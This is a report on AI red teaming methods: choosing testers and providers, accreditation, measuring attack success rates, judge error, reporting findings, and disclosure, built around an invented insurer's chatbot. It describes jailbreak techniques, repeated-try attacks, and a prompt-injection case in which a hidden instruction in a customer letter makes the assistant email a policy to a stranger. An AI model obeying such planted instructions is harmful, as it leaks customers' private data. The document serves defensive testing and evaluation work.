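The paper argues that public exercises supply testers who understand the norms of the places where people will use a system. This is most convincing for the Singapore exercise, since a tester can hardly judge an insult in a language she doesn't speak. But several of its authors worked for the organizers or their partners, and the paper reports almost no numerical results and no comparison group. It shows that organizers can recruit hundreds of volunteers, but not that those volunteers find more problems than a small professional team would.

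In the ARIA pilot, described in its report AI 700-2, NIST (2025) tested the same applications with fixed prompts, red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and field testers who used them as ordinary customers might. NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application isn't valid and reliable.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Field testers |
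|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television information | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. The highest score in each row, though, came from a different kind of testing. If the provider of Application C had relied on red teamers alone, it would have seen a much lower score than the fixed prompts gave.

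The field testers' high score for Application B is due to their questionnaires, which showed a worse opinion of the application than the red teamers had. Each score in the two right-hand columns averages two parts, one from trained annotators who read the conversations and one from the testers' own questionnaires. On the annotators' part alone, red teaming scored slightly higher than field testing for all three applications (3.75 against 3.58 for B). Ordinary users may therefore add information about what it is like to depend on a product, even where they expose no more failures than red teamers do.

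These figures don't show whether experts find more than lay people. The groups had different instructions, so a difference could come from the task or from the people, and NIST didn't score professional and amateur red teamers separately. A direct comparison would give security testers, insurance specialists and ordinary customers the same assistant, instructions and number of hours. Judges would then rate each finding's severity without knowing which group produced it. Until a committee has such results, recommending a particular mix of testers seems more defensible than requiring one.

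### Choosing a provider

Help Net Security reported in February 2026 that many buyers have trouble telling whether a firm can test how an AI system behaves in real use or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* gives buyers green flags and red flags to help them recognize superficial "jailbreak-only" services. The criteria also cover realistic threat models, the rigour of the evaluation, the quality of the tools, and governance.

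Suppose the insurer applies these headings to two bids. The first firm offers to send 20,000 known jailbreak prompts over a weekend and report a percentage for each category of harm. It hasn't asked who uses the assistant or what the assistant can open. The second firm asks for the system diagram and proposes to pose as a customer who wants to read somebody else's policy. It explains how it will confirm a leak, who will check the testers' verdicts and how it will protect the transcripts. The first bid has a poor threat model and no sign of rigour beyond the number of prompts. It may still be useful as a cheap regular check, as long as the insurer doesn't mistake it for the whole exercise.

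The buyer should ask whether the testers' tools suit the particular risks being tested. *AI red teaming design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a team hired to break into a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the doors, but they may arouse suspicion if the team is trying to fool the employees. The bank's choice of equipment therefore partly determines what the team can discover. Similarly, a tool that sends single messages can't find a flaw that appears only after a long conversation, however many messages it sends.

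A good proposal is limited evidence, because the people who write it may not do the testing. The insurer could name the testers in the contract and require its consent to any replacement. It could ask for a redacted report from an earlier exercise and look for findings that no standard prompt list would have produced. If the contract is large enough, the insurer could pay both firms for a one-day trial on a copy of the assistant with two or three planted flaws. The trial has the limits of any test with known answers, but it would probably reveal a firm that can only run a script.

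### What accreditation would check

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to a laboratory to check whether it is impartial, competent and able to produce valid results. Accreditation covers a stated list of activities, so a laboratory accredited for testing cryptographic modules can't present its AI red teaming as accredited.

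The assessors would look for risks to a red teaming laboratory's impartiality, such as a sister company that sells safety filters. They would check how the laboratory sets requirements for education, training, skills and experience, and how it authorizes and supervises testers. They would also examine its equipment, technical records, reports and handling of complaints. Experience and education therefore still matter to a laboratory, even though the ISO/IEC 19896 series no longer counts them as elements of an evaluator's competence.

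The methods would cause the most difficulty. A laboratory that develops its own method has to validate it by showing that it suits its intended use. A red team could plant known flaws in several systems and record how many its testers find, or have two teams examine the same system separately. Neither check would establish how well the method finds flaws nobody has imagined. A careful accreditation body might therefore accredit a laboratory for testing particular classes of attack, but not for open-ended exploration. Clients would then have to check closely what the accreditation covers, because it might exclude the most valuable part of the service.

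Accreditation also differs from certification. An accredited laboratory reports what it found, while a certifier states that a product, service or person meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC notes that evaluators under 19896-3 may belong to bodies operating under 17025, and reviewers to bodies operating under 17065, the standard for organizations that certify products, processes and services. This separation gives the client a second opinion from someone who did not run the tests.

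A certifier needs requirements to check. If TS 42119-7 is published as pure guidance, it will contain none, so the insurer could not use a certificate of conformity with it to judge the firm it was hiring.

A certifier could write its own scheme that turns some of the recommendations into requirements, such as two testers, a written attack scenario for each high risk and a reviewer for every serious finding. A certificate under that scheme could be genuine, but it would show conformity with the scheme rather than with TS 42119-7. The insurer would have to read the scheme to learn what the certificate means. An accredited laboratory that bases its own procedure on the guidance would be in a similar position.

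### Independence and inside knowledge

In advice to NIST, the think tank IAPS (2024) recommended giving outside evaluators and red teamers sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. Access and independence can conflict. An outside team depends on the developer for diagrams, accounts and logs, and a developer who dislikes the early findings may be slow to supply them. An in-house team already has most of this access, but its members may need the goodwill of the people whose work they criticize.

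Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove the pressure. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, two of the clearest accounts of it came from outsourced testers. One was on the team that paused the weather sensors. The other recalled that by the fifth day of testing, his boss had hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Managers at an outside firm usually hope for another contract, so they have their own reasons to keep the client happy.

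Inside knowledge can also limit what a tester thinks to try. One participant argued that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, and so run into the model's defences. This is plausible, but the participant was a university researcher, and the study didn't compare insiders with outsiders. Inside knowledge could just as easily help. An engineer who knew that the insurer's search matched customers partly by name might have thought of the joint-policy problem within an hour. Or she might have tested that feature herself months earlier and seen no reason to doubt it.

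For the insurer, the best arrangement is probably a mixed team under an outside lead, with one engineer assigned to answer questions and suggest weak spots. The risk department should hire the team and receive its report directly. The engineer shouldn't be able to veto a test or change a finding. This costs more than using either group alone, and a small company may have to borrow a tester from another department and say so in the report.

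A standard could protect the testers with a requirement that an assessor can verify:

> The provider *shall* record every instruction to stop, narrow or postpone a test, with the reason and the name of the person who gave it, and *shall* include this record in the final report.

A manager sometimes has a good safety reason to stop a test, and the clause would let her explain it. With the clause in place, anyone who read the weather-software testers' report would also have seen the order they were given. The clause wouldn't capture a hint from a boss, because nobody would record a hint as an instruction. For such cases, the contract should give the testers a named contact outside both the product team and their own line of management.

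## Measuring results and deciding whether they can be compared

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a team judges successful under a stated counting rule. Two teams can test the same assistant, see it fail equally often and report ASRs of 10% and 65% just because their counting rules differ. Readers can compare two rates only if both teams tried to estimate the same quantity and measured it accurately. Several well-known comparisons of jailbreaks don't meet these conditions.

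### Why standards bodies want comparable numbers

A buyer comparing how much two assistants leak and a developer checking whether last week's repair worked both need numbers that mean the same thing each time. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, with "common data, metrics, and scoring" for every participant, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. NIST's AI centre has complained that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

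Common scoring suits benchmarks better than red teaming, because red teamers improvise and two teams will have run different tests. Even one team can't repeat its own exercise exactly, because its testers will already know where some of the flaws are.

If a standards body gave every team the same list of attacks, developers would soon train their models to resist those attacks. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, keeps the questions in its new chemistry benchmark private for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A red team can rarely keep its attacks private, because the developer needs the successful prompts to fix the flaws.

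NIST doesn't want uniform measures everywhere, either. Its TEVV-Athlon draft helps each organization build an assessment for its own needs, because people use AI in so many ways. The insurer needs such an assessment to find out whether customers can read each other's policies, but it couldn't compare the result with a rival's score on a different custom test.

### What an attack success rate depends on

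In the simplest case, a team writes *n* harmful requests, sends each one once and has a judge mark every reply 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. The rate is then:

ASR = (sum of the judge's marks) / *n*

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because researchers usually report the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If the goal is to learn another customer's excess, a tester might make 50 attempts, and the team needs a rule for turning the 50 results into a single yes or no.

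The insurer's team could move its rate up or down with any of these choices:

| What the team decides | A choice that tends to lower the rate | A choice that tends to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Count only details that reach the customer | Also count cases where the search opens the wrong policy |
| Goals | Health details, which the output filter looks for | Excess amounts, which it ignores |
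| Attacks | Old jailbreaks from a public list | Questions about joint policies |
| Number of tries | One try per goal | Any success in ten tries |
| Sampling settings | Settings that give nearly the same reply each time | Settings that vary the replies, if any success in several tries counts |
| Judge | A rule that looks for one exact phrase | A language model that flags anything resembling personal data |

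None of these choices is dishonest, but readers cannot tell which ones the team made if the report gives only the percentage.

### One try or ten

Suppose each attempt at a goal has an independent 10% chance of success. A team that tries each of 100 goals once will report a success rate of about 10%.

A second team tries each goal ten times and counts it as achieved if any try succeeds. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so this team will report about 65%. In general, if one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

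Both figures are correct. Somebody who asks once has a 10% chance of success, and a fraudster who asks ten times has a 65% chance. If the insurer doesn't limit the number of questions, a patient attacker's chance may be higher than 65%.

A reader who sees only the 10% single-try rate can't work out the ten-try rate, because the calculation assumed that all the goals were equally hard. If ten of the 100 goals succeed on every try and the other 90 never do, both rates are 10%. If half the goals succeed 20% of the time and half never do, the single-try rate is still 10%, but the ten-try rate is about 45%. With an average of 10% per try, the ten-try rate could be anywhere from 10% to 65%, so the team has to publish results for each goal if it wants others to convert its figures.

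### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare red teaming with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. To conclude that the treatment is better, doctors have to generalize to other patients. They also have to decide that three-year survival is a good measure of "better", which it might not be if the treatment has terrible side effects.

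A red team takes the same two steps when it claims that one product is safer than another. The success rate it observes is only an estimate of what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, the chance that a defined kind of attacker pursuing a defined range of goals will succeed.

To define it, they propose a probabilistic threat model with three parts. The team states exactly which replies an ideal judge would count as harmful. It describes the goals from which it draws its requests and how likely each goal is to come up. It also sets the conditions of the attack, such as what resources the attacker has and whether he can develop attacks on the target itself.

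Two rates then support a comparison if they meet two conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence.** The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Nobody would judge a treatment by setting its two-year survival rate against another's three-year rate, however many patients took part.
- **Measurement validity.** Each observed rate must accurately reflect its probability. The requests have to represent the intended goals, and the judge has to apply the intended definition of harm.

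A larger sample helps with neither problem. It reduces random error, but the result may still be an estimate of the wrong thing. A precise definition isn't enough either. A team could define harm as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly.

Chouldechova and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions. A comparison that does not meet them may still reach a true conclusion, but the two rates are poor evidence for it.

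### Comparisons that fail

Their main example comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who attacked Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Huang and colleagues tested an existing method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. They reported a success rate of 31% for GCG and 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings the model uses to generate a reply.

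They gave the two methods very different numbers of tries. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps and then took one reply to each request. For their own method, they tried 49 settings and took eight replies at each, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a separate judge decided whether it counted as a success. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

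Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG a similar advantage by counting a success for any of the 392 strings it produced during its search. A defender of the original study could reasonably reply that 500 search steps also take effort, so the number of replies is a poor way to equalize the methods. But that objection supports comparing the methods at equal effort, which is different from comparing one reply with 392.

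They also tested whether the settings themselves made Llama 2 more vulnerable, by taking 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. The single-try rate stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for any success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures make replies more varied, which made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. A request with a 2% chance per try will succeed at least once in 49 tries about 63% of the time. The higher rates therefore came from combining varied replies with a rule that counts any success in 49 tries.

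Another of their examples concerns the baseline, the success rate when a team sends the harmful requests unchanged. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They allowed each method about 50 tries per request but tried each unchanged request only once, and 31% of the unchanged requests succeeded on the smallest Llama 2 model. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to that model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%.

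They used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so they warn against comparing the 83% directly with the 88%. The result still gives the insurer good reason to ask a firm selling an elaborate attack tool how the tool compares with simple repetition.

Some of the requests in that study were also not very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had treated a success rate above 80% in this category as a sign that the policy wasn't working, but a model could reach that rate by sensibly answering ordinary questions.

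Chouldechova and colleagues chose these studies as illustrations, so the studies don't show what share of published comparisons fail. Llama 2 is also old, and newer models may respond differently to repeated attempts, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose replies vary.

### What no success in 300 tries means

Suppose the insurer's team draws 300 attacks at random from a large library, sends each one once and gets no leaks. If the true success rate for that library were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Higher rates would make the result less likely. The team can therefore report an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of tries gives a quick approximation of this limit.

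The upper limit is valid only if the tries are independent. If the team had sent 30 prompts ten times each, and the assistant always treated a given prompt the same way, the team would in effect have run only 30 tests, and the upper limit would be nearly 10%.

It also depends on the judge. If the judge misses three leaks in every ten, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

Even with a perfect judge, the limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same library in the same way. A new attacker looks for the attack most likely to work instead of choosing at random, and he may use a technique that nobody had published when the team assembled its library. The tester who asked about joint policies found a leak that 300 stock jailbreaks could easily have missed. Running another 3,000 attacks from the library would lower the limit to about 0.1% without making the team any more likely to find that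 leak.

Even at a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What NIST asks of automated benchmarks

NIST has drafted guidance on reporting this kind of uncertainty, but for benchmarks rather than red teaming. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the initial public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

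AI 800-2 does not appear to be final. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, still linked to the January draft in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). NIST also plans guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 it opened for comment a separate draft on evaluating uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system.

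According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft of AI 800-2 asks evaluators to state what they want to measure and how they will use the results. Evaluators should also report confidence intervals or standard errors, and qualify their claims so they don't go beyond what the benchmark covers. For example, an evaluator might report that a model refused 97% of 500 harmful prompts, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points for similar prompts. Claiming that the model is 97% safe would go well beyond that evidence.

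A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, addresses the phrase "similar prompts" by separating a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently, as Executive Gov notes. This problem is harder for red teams because nobody has defined the population of all attacks on a chatbot.

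Smith reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks less effective for evaluations that are subjective or dynamic, or that involve people during the test. Most human-led red teaming fits that description. Some of the advice still applies to red teams, which can state their question in advance, record the system's settings and limit their claims to what they examined.

Confidence intervals are valid only for the part of the exercise where testers repeat an attack unchanged. Suppose a tester fails 19 times, learning a little from each reply, and succeeds on the 20th try. A confidence interval around that 5% success rate would not be valid, because the 20 tries were all different and she stopped when she succeeded. If she then sends the successful prompt 100 more times and it works 30 times, she can report a success rate of about 30% for that prompt, with a margin of error of roughly nine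 percentage points.

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also excludes red teaming from its scope, but red teams could use its distinction between scoring and prompts. Under the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always keep the scoring criteria and graders the same, but they may vary the prompts if they want to learn the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. A standard could similarly let red teamers choose their attacks but require them to judge the replies in the same way.

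The network also asks evaluators who refine a test as they go to record what they changed, why they changed it, and how the change affected the results. The insurer's team records the first two.

### When the judge is wrong

A person can't read 20,000 replies over a weekend, so teams often use a language model as the judge. It can make two kinds of error. It may miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. If α is the true rate of success, the rate the team should expect to observe is:

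Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 harmful replies and 49 harmless ones, so the team reports 6.7% when the true rate is 2%.

A team that knows both error rates can reverse the formula by subtracting the FPR from the observed rate and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. Here that gives 1.7% divided by 0.85, which is 2%. When successes are rare, however, the correction is sensitive to errors in the FPR. If the team had wrongly put the FPR at 3%, it would have calculated a true rate of more than 4%. For a small exercise, it's simpler to have a person read all 67 flagged replies and a random sample of the others.

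Using the same judge for two products doesn't guarantee that their results can be compared, because the judge may make different errors on each. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer. These figures fit a judge that flags 76% of real failures (the true positive rate) and 16% of non-failures (the false positive rate) on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

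Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two of their judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another test, their jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge reversed which model looked safer.

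The type of attack can also affect the judge. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to the prompt, which can make the model produce a rambling reply that looks harmful but gives no usable help. A judge that counts such replies as successes will make these jailbreaks look more effective than they are.

Chouldechova and colleagues therefore argue that standardizing the experimental set-up is not enough. Two laboratories could follow TS 42119-7 exactly, using the same prompts, settings and judge, and still rank two products wrongly. A standard would also need to require them to check the judge on each product and each type of attack.

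Evaluators usually check an automated judge by comparing its scores with human judgments. The International Network's guidance calls for doing this on a representative sample. In red teaming, a random sample might contain almost no harmful replies, so the team should also review extra replies that the judge flagged and adjust the error rates for the extra sampling.

People also disagree with each other. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 replies. One marks 30 as harmful and the other marks 18, with 15 in common. The rate of harmful replies is 15% or 9% depending on the reviewer, 7.5% if both must agree, and 16.5% if either is enough. A team that reports only the figure the reviewers agreed on after discussion makes the result look more certain than it was.

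Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which training and a second reading can reduce. But reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a stereotype or as dangerous advice, and then the team has to choose a definition. Replacing the reviewers with a language model only hides that choice. The model's assessments may also differ from those of specialists. When Scale tested about 30 models on chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, the models' assessments of how serious a question was differed significantly from experts' assessments, according to FedScoop. This is Scale's own account, and the evidence is indirect because the models were answering questions rather than judging a red team's results.

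The insurer avoided most of these difficulties by including a rare musical instrument in one invented policy. A simple program can search the replies for its name, and a person needs to check only for replies that describe the instrument without naming it. Teams should, where they can, design tests with a similarly clear sign of failure.

### The minimum before comparing two reports

A buyer should not compare the rates in two reports unless the teams used the same:

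- written definition of harm, including how to treat borderline replies
- goals, or a common pool from which both teams drew their goals at random
- limits on the attacker's access, knowledge, time and computing budget
- number of tries per goal, and rule for combining them
- judging procedure, with similar error rates on both systems or a correction for the difference

Each report also needs the number of goals, a confidence interval, and the version and settings of the system. Whether two tests should use the same settings depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer comparing two products wants each one set up as customers will receive it. A developer checking a repair wants everything except the repair to stay the same.

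A standard could make later comparisons easier by requiring teams to keep the result of every try, grouped by goal. If one firm counted each try separately and another counted a success when any of ten tries worked, the insurer could recalculate both rates under one rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this kind of recalculation is often impossible because researchers haven't kept detailed enough data.

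Two versions of one product are the easiest to compare correctly. The insurer could send 60 requests ten times each before a repair and again afterwards, using the same judge. It should withhold half the requests from the engineers, who might otherwise fix the assistant's answers to those 60 requests without repairing the search.

### When a count should stay a count

Suppose the insurer's testers hold 400 conversations with the assistant and report seven flaws. Reporting a failure rate of 1.75% (seven divided by 400) would be a mistake, because the testers didn't choose the conversations at random. They dropped lines of attack that weren't working and spent whole days on the ones that were, so a customer's chance of meeting one of these flaws could be far higher or lower.

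The count of seven also depends on whether the testers listed versions of one flaw separately. A total is a poor measure of risk anyway if it counts a clumsy greeting the same as a leaked medical history. If a second firm finds four flaws in another insurer's assistant, nobody can tell from the two totals which assistant is safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming isn't meant to measure anything. When it isn't, the team should report how many flaws it found, describe each one, and list the parts of the system it tested with the hours spent on each.

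The team can still produce a rate by designing a separate test around a flaw it has found. For example, it could create 50 invented joint policies whose holders have similar names, and ask one ordinary question about each. If the assistant gives details from the wrong policy in 20 cases, the rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. That rate applies to customers with joint policies and similar names, and the insurer can look up how many such customers it has.

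## Reporting findings and disclosing vulnerabilities

The insurer's directors, its regulator and the supplier of its language model did not watch the exercise, so the report has to describe the search as well as the seven flaws it found. Otherwise these readers cannot judge whether the search was thorough or hasty. Disclosing findings outside the company is harder because the usual procedure for disclosing security flaws assumes that somebody can fix them, and often nobody knows how to fix a flaw in a language model.

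### What a report should contain

An outsider needs about ten things to judge an exercise. The last column shows how fully each is covered in the Japan AI Safety Institute's list of contents for a red team's report.

| Item | What the insurer's team might write | In the Japanese list? |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Release 3.2 in staging, the model version and the filter settings | Only if the team counts it as a precondition |
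| Access | Customer accounts, diagrams and the code for the search; no view inside the model | Partly, as intrusion routes |
| Scope and exclusions | The search, filters and email function, but not the payment system or staff intranet | Partly, as scenarios and items to check |
| Time | 2 to 20 November, with 260 hours of manual work | Dates and times, but not hours |
| Team | Two attackers and an insurance specialist, hired by the risk department | No |
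| Methods | Public jailbreaks sent by a tool, then conversations by hand | Inputs and replies for successful attacks |
| Findings | Seven flaws, with an entry for each | Yes |
| Severity | A rating for each flaw, with reasons | In a second report |
| Failed attempts | 31 hours trying to extract the system prompt, without success | Not explicitly |
| Limits | No scanned policies in staging; two lines of attack still open on the last day | Not explicitly |

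The Japanese list is strongest on successful attacks. For each one, the team explains what it was trying to do, why it counted the attack as a success and what damage could follow. The list is weaker on the rest of the testing. If a report mentions no flaws in the email function, the testers may have attacked it for a week or never tried it, and the reader would need a record of failed attempts to know which. Most of the items missing from the list should already be in the exercise plan, so the team could attach the plan to the report.

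According to NeuralTrust, the evaluation and reporting phase in OWASP's manual covers reproducible scoring and how to present results to executives, engineers and compliance staff. The insurer's directors might get two pages and its engineers 80, but both versions should list the same findings. Otherwise, the directors could approve a launch without hearing about a flaw that the engineers know about. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's criteria for buyers list vague claims of complete coverage as a warning sign, so a frank statement of limits should count in a provider's favour.

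Any report templates in TS 42119-7 are still unpublished. Part 3 of the 29119 series already has templates for end-of-testing reports and incident reports, and the drafters could reuse both. They would need to add a record of the team and the lines of attack it abandoned, since these details matter more when testers improvise.

### One finding, from discovery to repair

On 11 November, one of the insurer's testers notices that the assistant has given her the excess from another customer's policy. The staging system holds only invented customers, so no one has been harmed yet. But the insurer's live website for brokers uses the same document search, and a broker may be able to see another broker's clients. The tester calls the exercise lead, who tells the security department the same afternoon through the route for urgent findings they agreed on before testing.

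She then writes the entry. A practitioner's *findings report template* sensibly requires that somebody who reads only one finding can understand what happened, how to reproduce it, who it affects and what to do. It also requires an assessment of human harm.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-03: the assistant reveals details of another customer's policy |
| Date and tester | 11 November, 14:20, tester B |
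| System | Release 3.2 in staging, with all filters on |
| Attacker's access | An ordinary customer account and the web chat |
| Steps | Log in as a joint policyholder whose name resembles another customer's. Ask what the excess is on the joint policy. |
| Correct reply | £200 |
| Actual reply | £350, from the other customer's policy |
| Evidence | Full conversation and the list of documents the search retrieved |
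| Repeat test | 20 failures among 50 invented joint policies with similar names |
| Possible harm | A stranger learns a customer's private details; a customer relies on the wrong excess when making a claim |
| Severity | High (feasibility 3, impact 3) |
| Detection | The alarms were on, but none went off |
| Suggested repair | Allow the search to open only the logged-in customer's documents |
| Not tested | Scanned policies; policies with three holders |

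The severity rating uses the same three-point scales as the risk scenarios. The manager responsible for the assistant objects to the 3 for impact because the output filter caught the health details and only excess amounts got through. The tester replies that the search retrieved the whole policy, so only that filter kept a stranger from seeing somebody's medical history. With an impact of 2 the total would be 5, which is still high, but the argument should go in the report so that the directors know how much depends on the filter.

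A low score can also mislead. For example, an error message that names the assistant's search software harms nobody directly, but it could help an attacker choose the next step. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns about such flaws and wants organizations to correct them too. Two minor flaws can also become serious when an attacker combines them. Adding two numbers for each flaw separately doesn't account for this, so the team should rate the combination as a separate finding.

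Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) instead. It mainly measures impact on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it suits F-03, which is a loss of confidentiality. It would poorly suit unequal answers to customers with similar policies, however serious they were. Under OWASP's criteria for buyers, a person should verify every high-severity finding, whichever scale the team uses.

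### Who may change the report

The institute divides the reporting between two people. The attack planner writes a report of the results, and the system's manager and other departments check it for factual errors. The manager then writes the final report, which covers the likelihood of an attack, the damage to the business and possible repairs.

This division makes sense because the testers probably don't know what a data breach would cost the insurer. But the manager also has a launch date to meet, and if the directors read only his version, he could describe F-03 as a rare confusion between similar names. A standard could require him to attach the red team's full report and a list of every change that reviewers requested. An assessor could check both in a few minutes.

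### Repair, retest and regression test

The insurer now needs an improvement plan. The institute recommends emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. For F-03, the engineers could today switch off questions about joint policies, next week block any reply that draws on another customer's document, and before launch rebuild the search's access rules. The institute also wants plans to combine prevention, detection and response, so the engineers add an alarm for when the search opens the wrong customer's file.

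They could instead use the system prompt to tell the model never to discuss other people's policies. That would be quick, but the model might not always follow the instruction. The institute lists filters and similar defences as useful against varied inputs, but cautions that none reliably prevents an attack. An access rule in the search is stronger because the model never receives the document.

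Under the guide, the organization dissolves the red team once management approves the plan. It later follows up by reviewing the settings or running another red teaming exercise if necessary. The tester who understands F-03 best may have left by then, so the insurer should reserve a day of her time in the contract for the retest. She should try new questions as well as the original ones.

The retest covers one release, and a later change could bring the flaw back. Braintrust, a company that sells software for testing AI products, warns that a colleague tidying up the system prompt may delete a security instruction if only an old report explains why it is there. Braintrust recommends turning each confirmed finding into a regression test, which developers repeat after later changes. For each test, developers specify the input that reproduces the attack, the safe behaviour and a clear rule for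 passing. Braintrust profits from this advice, but regression testing is normal practice in software engineering.

For F-03, a program could ask the 50 questions before every release and fail the release if the search opened another customer's document, even if the reply looked harmless. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's manual also recommends regression tests, and pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in the live service. Regression tests guard only against the return of known flaws, so exploratory exercises will still be just as necessary as the list of passed tests grows.

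### How coordinated disclosure works

The insurer's own engineers built the search, so they could repair F-03 without telling anyone outside the company. F-05, by contrast, is a weakness in the rented model, which thousands of other businesses may use. A tester hides an instruction in a letter from an invented customer, and the insurer's staff add the letter to the document store. When the assistant reads the letter, the model follows the instruction and emails the policy to a new address.

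For ordinary software, the insurer would follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. ISO/IEC 29147, a 2018 standard, gives requirements and recommendations for vendors that receive such reports. A vendor publishes a contact address and a disclosure policy, acknowledges each report, investigates it and keeps the reporter informed. When it has a remedy, it publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and explaining how users can protect themselves. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how the vendor confirms and repairs the flaw internally.

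If several vendors' products have the same flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them release their fixes together, so that the first advisory doesn't expose the other vendors' customers. By default, the center publishes the flaw 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, while many security researchers allow 90 days. A deadline gives the vendor time to act and prevents it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

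### Where the procedure fits AI badly

**Shared flaws.** The letter that fooled the insurer's assistant may also work on models from other companies, and the insurer has no list of the products built on them. Sinha and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had the same one. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. When anyone can download a model, even perfect coordination would come too late for some users, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

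Researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress on preventing them. Sinha and colleagues note that ordinary security has a few similar problems, such as Spectre, a class of processor flaws. Spectre has no general fix, so the industry blocks particular attacks and makes the rest harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend handling AI flaws the same way, recording the general weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. They also expect disclosure to take longer and involve more participants.

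A longer timetable is unlikely to help when no repair is coming, because the insurer's competitors would keep using the model without knowing about the weakness. It would be better to base the deadline on how long businesses need to protect themselves. The supplier could warn customers within days that hidden instructions in documents may trigger emails, and keep the text of the letter confidential for longer.

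The insurer can act on such a warning without a better model. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP, in its 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications, recommends building the surrounding system so that fooling the model breaks nothing important. For F-05, the engineers could let the assistant send email only to the address already on the customer's file. The report should then list the finding as "contained" instead of "fixed", because the model will still follow the letter's instructions, and the next feature the insurer adds may allow them to do more harm.

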